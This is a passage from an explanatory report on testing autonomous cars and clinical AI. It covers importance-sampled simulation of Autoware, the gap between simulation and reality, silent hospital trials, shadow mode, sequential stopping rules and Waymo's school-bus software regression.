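Four verdicts changed between the versions. For cut-ins, failures fell from 14 of 46 cases to none of 36. Chance is very unlikely to explain a change that large, so either the test cases or the software set-up must have differed. Testers who report a "pass" therefore need to record exactly which cases they ran and on which version.

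Some results also make the driving seem safer than it was. Autoware did not steer aside in any of the 153 runs in which an oncoming vehicle entered its lane. It avoided a collision in 44 of them only because the vehicles happened to miss each other or the run ended early. It passed the test in which a vehicle drifted in from the next lane, but it left an aggressively small gap in about half of those runs.

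In the cut-in test, the car braked at about 2 metres per second squared whatever the situation, and by the study's measurements only two runs required more than that. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the car can brake hard enough in an emergency, even though some of the cases were graded as high-risk.

Liu and colleagues attach a confidence level to each pass. Their method assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, over a wider range for easy cases than for hard ones. In the cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The confidence level is then only as reliable as that assumption, but in their own traffic simulation they found a failure that appears only when two vehicles are in a particular relative position.

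### Traffic with one bad driver in it

For their other test, the driving intelligence test, Liu and colleagues simulated whole laps of Mcity in traffic. The route includes six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Standard models of human driving never crash, so the researchers added mistakes. At each moment, every simulated driver has a small probability of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles.

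They then adjusted these probabilities to match local crash records. If *A*ₖᵢ is the frequency of crash type *k* that error *i* causes, and *I*ᵢ is the factor by which they scale that error up or down, the simulated frequency of crash type *k* is:

*R*ₖ = Σ *A*ₖᵢ × *I*ᵢ

A program calculates factors between 0.5 and 2 that bring these frequencies as close as possible to the real ones. The formula assumes that making an error twice as common doubles the crashes it causes, which is only roughly true, so the researchers reran the simulation and repeated the adjustment. They ended with 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The match shows that the adjustment worked, but it is weaker evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic in other ways, because the researchers tuned the simulator to crash data from the same state.

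Next, they made one nearby vehicle at a time act as an adversary. At each moment, the program estimates how likely a human driver is to make each manoeuvre open to a nearby vehicle, and how likely that manoeuvre is to cause a crash. It multiplies the two probabilities, adds up the products for each vehicle, and picks the vehicle with the highest total as the adversary. The others keep driving normally.

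In the study's first version, Liu and colleagues explain that they multiply the probability of the adversary's dangerous manoeuvre by 3,000, up to a limit of 1 in 10 at junctions and 1 in 100 elsewhere. At a junction, a probability of 1 in 10,000 would rise to 3 in 10, so the limit holds it at 1 in 10 and the manoeuvre's weight is 1/1,000, as in the red-light example. If a run contains several such changes, their weights multiply.

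About 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing, gave a rate of 3.01 crashes per thousand miles for Autoware, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware is a research platform, and Liu and colleagues note that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

The car in the study crashed once every 332 miles, so ordinary simulation would also have measured its crash rate fairly quickly. Importance sampling becomes essential for a car that crashes about as rarely as people do, and the study did not test one. The program also estimates danger from how a human driver would respond in the car's place. If a car has a weakness that people don't share, the program may miss the moments that expose it, and those failures will appear no more often than in ordinary simulation.

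The laps also exposed three failures that were not on the list of 14 skills:

- When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it.
- When Autoware had the right of way, it didn't slow for a driver who was plainly not going to stop until that driver was already in its path. This caused several crashes.
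- While turning left on a green light, it stopped in the junction for a vehicle that was facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights.

The last of these was new to the testers, but Autoware's manual already listed it as a limitation. According to the first version, the crash rate excludes laps in which the car got stuck, although a stuck car can block an ambulance, as a Waymo car did in San Francisco.

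### Ten passes on the track

Liu and colleagues also tried both tests at the real Mcity, mainly to show that testers can run them there. They tested a Tesla Model 3 using Full Self-Driving on two skills: responding to a vehicle turning left in front of it, and to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. A dummy car and a dummy child rode on low robotic platforms that the Tesla could drive over without damage. The Tesla used its own cameras and got no information from the testers. It passed all five cases for each skill.

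Ten passes are too few for the 3/*n* shortcut to be accurate, but the exact equation, (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, gives an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. For each skill alone, which had five passes, the bound is 45%. The Tesla did much better than Autoware had done on the same skills in simulation, but ten passes can't show that it fails rarely. All ten cases also took place in good conditions at about 20 mph.

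For the traffic test, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove around the empty track among virtual vehicles. The researchers again bypassed perception by sending the virtual vehicles' positions straight to the software. Over several laps, they observed crashes like those in simulation. In one, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it.

### What the traffic model leaves out

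Importance sampling gives an unbiased crash rate only for the traffic that the simulator contains. If the model has no floods, *P*(*x*) is zero for every run with a flood, so those runs have zero weight and add nothing to the estimated crash rate. The same is true if the model omits closed lanes, officers directing traffic by hand or power cuts, all of which have caused trouble for real driverless cars.

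Suppose a car crashes 0.5 times per million miles in a simulator without road closures. On real roads, one mile in 1,000 has a closure, and the car crashes once per 1,000 of those miles. Closures then add one crash per million miles, so the true rate is about 1.5, three times the estimate. Simulating ten times as many miles would narrow the margin of error around 0.5 but wouldn't correct the estimate, because the simulator would still have no closures.

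Liu and colleagues call the gap between simulation and reality one of the most significant challenges for their method. They trace it to how realistic the simulated sensor data are and how realistically the simulated people behave. They propose adding sensor simulation and learned models of the world, and note that testers can add more skills to the competency test.

These changes would help with perception failures and odd driving, but they don't answer the objection about missing events. Better sensor simulation would make a simulated flood look real to the car, but somebody would still have to decide to simulate one. The study's operating domain excludes bad weather, so that part of the objection falls outside its claims. The objection still applies to events within the domain, such as roadworks on a sunny afternoon.

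### Counting patients instead of miles

The same arithmetic applies to medical systems, counting patients instead of miles. If the doctors in Utah's prescription pilot found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of dangerous renewals at 1.2%. If they also found none among the next 1,000, the bound would fall to 0.24%. At that rate, a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would make 240 dangerous renewals a year. Utah later required 250 reviews for each group of drugs, which would give a bound of 1.2% for each group if the reviews found no dangerous renewals.

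Only patients who have a disease count towards the evidence that a diagnostic tool rarely misses it. To show that the tool misses no more than 1% of cases, researchers need to test it on about 300 of these patients without a miss.

Comparing two treatments takes even more patients. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates of harm, *r*₁ and *r*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

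7.85 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)² person-years

In a 13-week trial of the bionic pancreas with 326 participants, severe low-glucose events occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 person-years in the bionic-pancreas group and 10.8 in the standard-care group. If those were the true rates, reliably detecting the difference would take about 470 person-years in each group, or nearly 3,800 people in a trial of the same length.

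Testers of diagnostic tools can save effort as the Michigan researchers did. If only 1% of real patients are sick, testers can still fill half of a test set with stored scans of sick patients and give each of those scans a weight of 0.01 / 0.5, or 1/50. As with floods, the result doesn't account for any kind of patient missing from the archive. An insulin pump can't be tested on stored records, because each dose changes the patient's next glucose reading. Its developers need real or simulated patients.

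## Do results from simulators and trial runs carry over to real use?

Developers usually test a system in simulation, then on a closed track or in a laboratory. Next they run it on live data without acting on its outputs, then let it act under supervision, on a small scale at first. Later stages are more realistic, but they cost more and expose more people to failures. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends moving between simulated and live tests, partly because nobody knows how AI components will perform in untested scenarios.

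### What a simulator gets wrong

A driving simulator has to imitate what the sensors record, how the car moves and how other people behave. Simulated images may lack glare or reflections, and a simulated tyre may grip better than a real one. Other people's behaviour is even harder to imitate. Many simulators replay recorded traffic, in which the other drivers can't react to anything new. Suppose the recording has a car 15 metres behind the one under test, and new software brakes at 4 metres per second squared for 3 seconds. The tested car ends up 18 metres behind its recorded position (½ × 4 × 3²), so the car behind drives into it, whereas a real driver would have slowed down.

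*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) defines a false alarm as a simulated failure that would not happen in reality. The opposite error, false confidence, occurs when the simulator is easier than reality and a real failure never appears. The paper surveys 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception results and 96 compared the car's behaviour or path, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Most of these studies therefore can't establish whether a car that passes in simulation would also pass on the road. More realistic images may help, but an image that looks right to a person can still lead the software to a different decision than the real scene would.

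How good a simulator needs to be depends on the test. Engineers who took part in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that a simulator may be adequate for testing planning but unsuitable for perception. For instance, the Michigan track tests with virtual traffic bypassed perception, so they could expose planning failures but not missed detections.

### The same tests on a real car

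*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports matching tests of two driving systems in simulation and on a small car on an indoor track. One system used a neural network, trained on real pictures from one room, to turn camera images directly into steering. The other detected obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor and then planned a path.

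The researchers also used two set-ups between full simulation and full reality. In one, the real car moved but the software received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, they inserted virtual obstacles into the car's real sensor data. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

| Test | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
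| Camera system, hard layout | 5 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, hard layout | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, new room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, new room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On an easier layout, neither system failed in any set-up. Including those runs, 5 of 29 runs (17%) failed in simulation and 7 of 29 (24%) failed in reality. No test failed in both, and the simulated and real results differed for three of the six combinations of system and layout. A tester who compared only the totals might miss this and trust the simulator, because the overall failure rates are close.

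The camera system probably failed in simulation because the simulated pictures were unfamiliar to it. In the new room, the real background was unfamiliar, and the simulated version seems to have hidden that change. The lidar system's failures came from perception, because it completed all eight real runs when the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles.

The simulated car also turned left in a circle with a radius 45% too small. Using the real car removed almost all of the error in movement, but the camera system still failed every run on the hard layout. In this experiment, errors in the sensor data mattered more than errors in the physics.

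The researchers also compared paths using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest lead that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, without either turning back. For the camera system on the hard layout, the distance between the simulated and real paths was 3.25 metres, on a track 4 metres across. Mixed reality cut this to 0.30 metres. For the lidar system, it cut the distance from 1.37 to 0.84 metres. Some of the remaining difference may be normal variation, because the real car failed in only half of its runs and so can't have followed the same path every time.

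Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every test, but the counts are small. With 4 failures in 8 runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The method also has to be used in the real location, so Lambertenghi and colleagues had to take the car into the new room to find out that its camera system failed there.

### Generated tornadoes and elephants

Testers can compare simulated roadworks with real ones, but some scenes are too rare for this comparison. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, February 2026) describes a generator for such scenes. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos to generate interactive 3D scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a typed instruction, rearrange the traffic, or convert a dashcam video into a test.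 Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

The generator makes it much easier to test events that the fleet has never recorded. But Waymo gives no figures for how closely its software's behaviour in these scenes matches its behaviour on real roads. Lidar is a particular concern because ordinary video shows what a flood looks like, but not what a laser scanner would record. Still water, for example, can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor. If the generator doesn't reproduce this correctly, the simulated flood will be easier or harder to detect than a real one.

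Testers could check the generator against real events. They could set aside 60 recorded events, recreate each from a short description, run the same software on both versions, and compare its first decisions. If all 60 pairs agreed, the upper bound on the rate of disagreement would be 5% by the rule of three. That bound would hold only for events like the 60, which probably wouldn't include scenes as rare as an encounter with an elephant. Testers can stage parts of stranger scenes, for example by driving through shallow water on a track, and compare the sensor data with the generated version.

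A failure in an invented scene is useful even if the scene is unrealistic, because engineers can try to reproduce it on a track. A pass is much weaker evidence, and whether the car passes also depends on what the test requires it to do. The Waymo car in San Antonio detected the floodwater before driving into it, so even a perfectly realistic simulated flood would have exposed the defect only if the test required the car to stop.

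### Silent trials in hospitals

In a silent trial, a model makes predictions about current patients, but the hospital hides the predictions from clinicians and later compares them with what happened. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model predicted how long children with heart conditions would stay in hospital, and the trial covered 1,052 admissions.

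A silent trial checks whether the data arrive on time and in the expected form, and how many alarms staff would get. It can also expose a flaw in earlier tests. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system, gives the example of developers who chose past patients using facts that became known only later. For example, if they left out everyone who went home within a day, the silent trial will be the first time the model is run on such patients.

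*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that changed the deployment of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On held-back images from the original collection, the model's AUROC was 0.90. In the silent trial of 523 kidneys, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney.

The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. The researchers added age and side to the model's inputs, but the AUROC rose only to 0.51. Then they found that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model raised the AUROC to 0.84 without any change to the model. A doctor would have had little reason to suspect the file format, and testing on the original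 images could not have exposed the problem.

The researchers had used the first trial's patients to find the repair, so they couldn't test it fairly on the same patients. They retrained the model on both sets of patients and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The version that used age and side had an AUROC of 0.91. It flagged 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery and cleared 54% of the rest, so about one in five of the kidneys it flagged needed surgery. It might spare many infants further tests, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to operate.

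Performance also fell in a more recent trial of a system built from several language-model agents, which looked for side effects of cancer immunotherapy in doctors' notes (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*). Its F1 score for current side effects was 0.92 on past notes and 0.72 in a three-month silent trial on 884 new ones. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the second score also covers whether doctors thought the treatment was the cause and how certain they were. The researchers attribute the fall to changes in patients and in how doctors wrote their notes.

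Performance often falls in real use, but not always. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of medical AI after development. In one, a model for deciding on blood cultures stayed stable in live monitoring while clinicians could not see its outputs. The paper also cites a 2026 review of such silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that researchers use different terms, report different things and have no formal guidance. A hospital told that a model "passed a silent trial" therefore still has to ask how long the trial ran, how many patients it included and what target the model had to meet. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, clinical experts at Duke University's health system help set the targets before anyone builds the model. The measures include the number of alerts per shift as well as accuracy.

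### Shadow mode in cars and shops

Engineers call a silent trial in a car fleet "shadow mode." A person or an older version of the software drives, while the new version receives the same sensor data and produces steering and braking commands that the car does not carry out. The car saves the moments when those commands differ from how it was driven, and engineers review them. Tesla said in 2019 that it had used its customers' cars this way to test software that predicts when another vehicle will cut in.

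Shadow mode lets a fleet collect rare events quickly and at little risk. But the new software isn't steering, so the test doesn't show how it would handle the results of its own decisions. Suppose that at 25 metres per second (56 mph) it plans a path half a degree too far to the left. If it were steering, the car would drift about 22 centimetres sideways each second, and with 90 centimetres to spare it would leave its lane in about four seconds unless the software corrected the error. In shadow mode the human driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the log contains a series of harmless-looking half-degree differences and no evidence of whether the software would have corrected them.

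Shadow mode can also make a sensible system look bad. For example, the shop that sells 100 cartons of milk a day has a stock target of 460, and a new ordering agent runs silently with a target of 480. On the first day the agent proposes 120 cartons, but the shop's buyer orders 100 as usual. The next day the stock is still 20 short of the agent's target, so the agent proposes 120 again. After 30 days, its proposals exceed the buyer's orders by 600 cartons. If the agent had been in control, it would have ordered the extra 20 only once.

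A silent trial also wouldn't reveal a bullwhip effect caused by the agent, because the agent's orders never reach a supplier. Similarly, a silent trial of a self-driving car can't show how other drivers would react to its manoeuvres, because the car never makes them.

### When people act on the outputs

Silent trials in hospitals, where no one acts on a model's predictions, don't show how clinicians or patients will respond to them. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, tested a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment at the University Hospital of Zurich. In a 13-month silent trial, its AUROC was 0.61, down from 0.65 on past appointments but still better than chance. The hospital then began phoning high-risk patients to remind them and left others uncalled for comparison, with patients assigned largely at random. Of the 274 patients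 in the phone group, 21.9% missed their appointment, compared with 22.0% of the 460 others.

Only 158 of the 274 answered the phone. They missed fewer appointments than those who did not answer (18.4% against 26.7%), but people who answer the phone may be more reliable anyway. The study shows that an accurate prediction can have very little effect, although it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The results are compatible with a true reduction of up to about six percentage points.

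People may also follow bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on a language model that advised clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2024. Doctors who reviewed 1,469 visits found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, a risk present in the clinician's first version of the notes was gone from the final version. A silent trial could have found the harmful recommendations, but it couldn't have shown how many of them clinicians would adopt or how many of their own mistakes they would correct.

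Gallifant and colleagues followed their silent trial with a randomised study of 17 research staff. With the system's help, the median time to review a note fell from about seven minutes to four, and agreement between reviewers rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers got a note entirely right somewhat more often, but their accuracy in grading the severity of side effects did not clearly improve. They probably agreed more partly because they were accepting the same suggestions, not only because they were right more often.

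### Supervised pilots

The next stage is a pilot, in which the system acts but a person can prevent or correct a mistake. For AI agents in pathology laboratories, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends explicit human approval, limited access to other systems and a fallback that staff have tested. In a car, a safety driver sits behind the wheel. A shop can require a buyer to approve orders, or limit how much an agent may spend. For example, Claude's small starting balance at the Wall Street Journal's kiosk kept the cost of its mistakes low.

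After a trial run, an organization may drop a system instead of expanding its use. *AI-support for the detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions* (van Leeuwen, Meijer and colleagues) describes a radiology department that evaluated a tool for detecting blocked arteries in the brain for a year in ordinary work. The department then stopped using the tool because it missed too many blockages, staff used it unevenly and the price was hard to justify.

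Supervision fails if the supervisor stops paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Watching a machine that nearly always works is dull, so supervisors tend to pay less attention as the system improves.

The number of interventions is a poor measure of safety, partly because it depends on the safety driver as well as the software. Suppose that a car's software makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles. A cautious driver takes over every time it does, and also nine times per 1,000 miles when the car would have been fine. An inattentive driver catches half of the mistakes and never takes over needlessly. The first test produces 10 interventions per 1,000 miles and the second produces 0.5, although the software is the same and the second test is far more dangerous.

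The number of takeovers also falls if the company moves its tests to easier roads or tells drivers to wait longer before taking over. California published each company's yearly total of these takeovers, known as disengagements, but the totals are weak evidence of which company's car was safer because they don't account for the difficulty of each route. A company can replay each takeover in simulation to estimate whether the car would have crashed, but the estimate depends on how well the simulator predicts what other road users would have done.

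Clinicians' approvals of a model's output are just as ambiguous. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that users who often agree with a model may be relying on it appropriately or too much. To find out which, a hospital can have a second clinician judge a random sample of cases without seeing the model's output.

### A stopping rule set in advance

Managers who watch a trial run's results as they arrive can nearly always find a reason to continue. Checking repeatedly also raises the chance of a false positive. If they run an ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate at five evenly spaced points and act on the first positive result, that chance is about 14%. A sequential test avoids this by setting the decision rule for every possible check before the trial starts.

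The standard version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two failure rates. Suppose that a clinician checks each of a system's decisions before it takes effect. The hospital would accept dangerous errors in 1% of decisions (*p*₀), because the clinician catches them, but not in 5% (*p*₁). It keeps a running score that starts at zero:

- each dangerous error adds ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀) = ln 5 = 1.609
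- each sound decision adds ln[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)] = ln(0.95 / 0.99) = −0.0412

The score is the logarithm of how much better the 5% rate explains the results than the 1% rate does. To keep the chance of either wrong verdict at about 5%, the hospital halts the pilot if the score reaches ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.944, and moves to the next stage if it falls to −2.944. In between, it carries on. The rule fits in a small table:

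| Dangerous errors so far | Halt if the latest came by case | Move on if there are no more by case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
| 1 | – | 112 |
| 2 | 8 | 152 |
| 3 | 48 | 192 |

If there are no errors in the first 72 cases, the pilot can move on. Each error adds about 40 cases to that requirement. The method needs many more cases when errors have to be rare. The hospital would need about 3,300 cases in a row without an error to distinguish a rate of one error in 10,000 decisions from one in 1,000. It also has to define a dangerous error before the pilot starts, or staff may be tempted to reclassify an error that would halt the pilot.

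Some events are reason enough to stop a system, with no statistical analysis needed. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a paper on AI in women's reproductive health, recommends suspending a system when the inputs it needs are unavailable, as well as when its performance falls outside preset limits.

A simple count of failures can also work as a stopping rule. When Waymo resumed freeway rides in June 2026, it could have set a rule to stop them after three more entries into closed lanes. That rule would have ended the rides before the fourth of that autumn's eleven entries, unless several cars entered closed lanes at almost the same time. This had already happened in the spring, so a fleet whose cars all run the same software version may need to pause after the first serious failure.

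### Growing in stages

A trial's results apply to the conditions in which it ran, so developers usually relax those conditions a few at a time. Aurora, for example, ran its lorries only in the daytime before adding night driving, and Utah's prescription pilot reduces doctors' checks in steps. If a developer changes the place, the weather and the caseload all at once and failures rise, it will be hard to tell which change caused the rise.

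A small trial limits the harm but also reveals fewer failures. If a failure happens once in 100,000 miles, 20 cars that each drive 100 miles a day will encounter it about once every 50 days, while 3,000 such cars will encounter it about three times a day.

Some failures come from scale and won't appear in a small pilot, however long it lasts. In a power cut, a fleet of 20 cars might need two remote assistants at once, whereas hundreds of cars can create a queue for help, as they did in San Francisco. A specialist eye clinic can absorb the needless referrals from one screening site but perhaps not from a hundred. A wholesaler will hardly notice if one shop's agent orders 60 extra cartons of milk after a hot day, but if 500 shops use the same agent, the wholesaler gets orders for 30,000 extra cartons on the same morning. Operators can test for this before they expand, for example by having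 every car in a region send a practice request for help at the same moment and measuring how long the last car waits for a response.

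## Do repairs and software updates hold?

A trial tests one version of a system, but developers keep changing the software afterwards. An update can introduce a failure into software that used to work correctly, which engineers call a regression. Amazon's two drones at Pendleton fell after such an update to their lidar. The best-documented regression in a driverless car involves Waymo and school buses, and also shows how hard it is to tell whether a repair has worked.

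### The release of 20 August 2025

Drivers in both directions generally have to stop for a US school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the arm folds back. Waymo's software had a long-standing feature that kept its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses.

Waymo's filing to NHTSA for recall 25E084 explains how the two came into conflict. The release of 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The filing gives these dates:

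- **Mid-September 2025:** most of the fleet receives the release.
- **22 September:** a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then carries on before the stop arm has folded back. Waymo's monitoring picks up the event, the first known case.
- **October:** engineers looking into a rise in such events find the cause.
- **30 October:** a safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule.
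- **5 to 17 November:** Waymo installs the fix on the fleet in stages.
- **10 December:** Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 cars.

Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. It repaired the last car eight weeks after the first known event. The filing doesn't mention going back to the previous software version, which would have removed the fault sooner but also undone any other improvements in the release.

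The public record includes more violations than the 12 citations. The school district in Austin, Texas, had video of 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Its bus drivers had reported none of them. The district found them when a case in Atlanta prompted it to check its bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Atlanta's schools had counted six more since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the filing is right that the fault first appeared with the August release, any of Atlanta's six that happened before then must have had another cause.

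### How two sound parts can fail together

A simplified planner shows how better predictions could produce worse driving. Suppose that a waiting car moves off whenever

*p* × *B* > *M*

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the bus is trying to pull away, *B* is the penalty for blocking it, and *M* is the penalty for driving past. With *B* = 10 and *M* = 3, the car moves off when *p* is above 30%. The old prediction software gives a stopped bus a *p* of 10%, so the car waits, but the new software raises this to 40%, so the car moves off.

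The 40% figure may well be more accurate, because stopped buses do pull away before long. Testing the predictions alone would show an improvement, and testing the planner with the old predictions would show no fault, because the planner hasn't changed. The failure would appear only when the planner is tested with the new predictions. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described this problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015).

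In this model, the weakness existed before August, because the planner could already let other considerations outweigh the duty to wait. With the old predictions, none happened to. Waymo's fix changed the priorities so that getting out of a bus's way no longer outranks waiting for it. This is a sounder repair than restoring the old predictions, because it should still work after the next change to the prediction software, though it still depends on the car recognising that the lights are flashing.

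A single model can also get worse on some cases while its average score rises. Suppose an old model reads 900 of 1,000 scans correctly and its replacement reads 920. The new model may have corrected 60 of the old one's mistakes and made 40 new ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) calls these new errors "negative flips". They can do disproportionate harm. In experiments for *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found that a more accurate update could make people and software perform worse together, because people had learned when to trust the old version.

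### What would have caught it

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that every new version must pass, usually including one for each past failure. To catch the August fault, the suite needed a test in which the complete software waited at a stopped bus until its arm folded back.

It probably also needed many such tests. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company's cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If the figure is 3,000, or about one per car, and the 200 or so cars in Austin have a proportional share, they would encounter about 200 buses a week. The district counted an average of 1.5 violations a week, which would be one in about 130 encounters. At that rate, a suite of 20 varied bus scenarios would miss the fault 86% of the time, and testers would need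 about 390 scenarios for a 95% chance of catching it. The estimate is rough, partly because Peña didn't say how many of the buses had stopped.

Replaying logged drives is a cheaper way to get that many cases. Engineers feed recorded sensor data to the new software and look for decisions that differ from the old version's. Waymo's earlier software had waited at many buses, so replaying those recordings would very likely have shown the new version trying to leave, even if nobody had foreseen the conflict. But if a release changes 1% of decisions across a million recorded moments, engineers have 10,000 differences to review, and most will be harmless or improvements. An automatic check for cars passing an extended stop arm would bring the important ones to the top, but engineers would have to write it first.

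Like shadow mode, replay can't show the results of the new software's decisions. If the new software stopped the car two metres further forward, a lorry might hide the bus's lights, and the recording doesn't contain that view.

In a gradual release, a developer installs the new version on a few cars first and compares their record with the rest of the fleet's. On the estimates above, 100 cars would have encountered about 200 school buses in two school weeks, with a 79% chance of at least one violation. But a violation that causes no crash or complaint is easy to overlook, as Austin's experience showed. Cars in a July trial would also have encountered hardly any school buses.

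A long safety record cannot replace these checks. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The faulty release came the next month. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, treats the school bus cases as proof that miles driven on earlier software are weak evidence about a newer version.

### Violations after the repair

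On 5 November Waymo assured the Austin school district that software updates were in place. Five more violations followed, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates weren't working. But all five violations happened by 14 November, and Waymo didn't finish installing the fix until the 17th, so some or all of these cars may still have had the old software.

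That explanation doesn't cover later violations. On 1 December a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. On 19 December, another Waymo drove through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January. A further violation, on 25 March 2026, became part of an NTSB investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

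The repair may still have helped. Austin had five violations between 17 November and mid-January, a little over eight weeks, of which about three were school holidays. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, the roughly five school weeks would have produced about eight violations. Even if the rate hadn't changed, there would be nearly a one in five chance of seeing five or fewer. The repair didn't end the violations, and these counts are not enough to tell whether it made them much less frequent.

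On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars, to review whether a completed recall had fixed the defect. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified came after the repair. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The school districts' public counts put most of the violations before the repair, so the agency must be using a different set of incidents.

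The repair could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and 18 weeks passed between the repair and the March violation. If 10 incidents fell in the first period and 15 in the second, most would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have dropped by a quarter.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. By early November, Austin's buses had run for roughly 20 more school weeks. Even at the winter's lower rate of about one violation a week, 20 weeks with none would be almost impossible by chance, so some later change probably worked, at least where buses carry cameras. But a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, as happened in the first known case.

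To judge the repair properly, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after it. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each car, every relevant software change since March 2020, and the results of all related tests.

Peña also said that Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman's rough comparison suggests the opposite. Waymo had 24 violations among 200 cars, or 12%, compared with about 1% for human drivers in the area. A robotaxi probably drives about three times as far in a week as a private car, which would narrow the gap to perhaps four to one per mile. Neither comparison accounts for how many stopped buses each driver encountered.

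### Repairing the cause or the recorded cases

The recall describes one way for a car to pass a stopped bus. The recorded cases suggest that there were several.

| Case | What the car did | Would the new priority have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | Stopped on a side street, then drove around the front of the bus | Perhaps not: Waymo said the lights and stop sign were out of view |
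| Several Austin videos | Drove straight past | Not if the car never began to stop |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Stopped, asked a remote agent and got a wrong answer | No |

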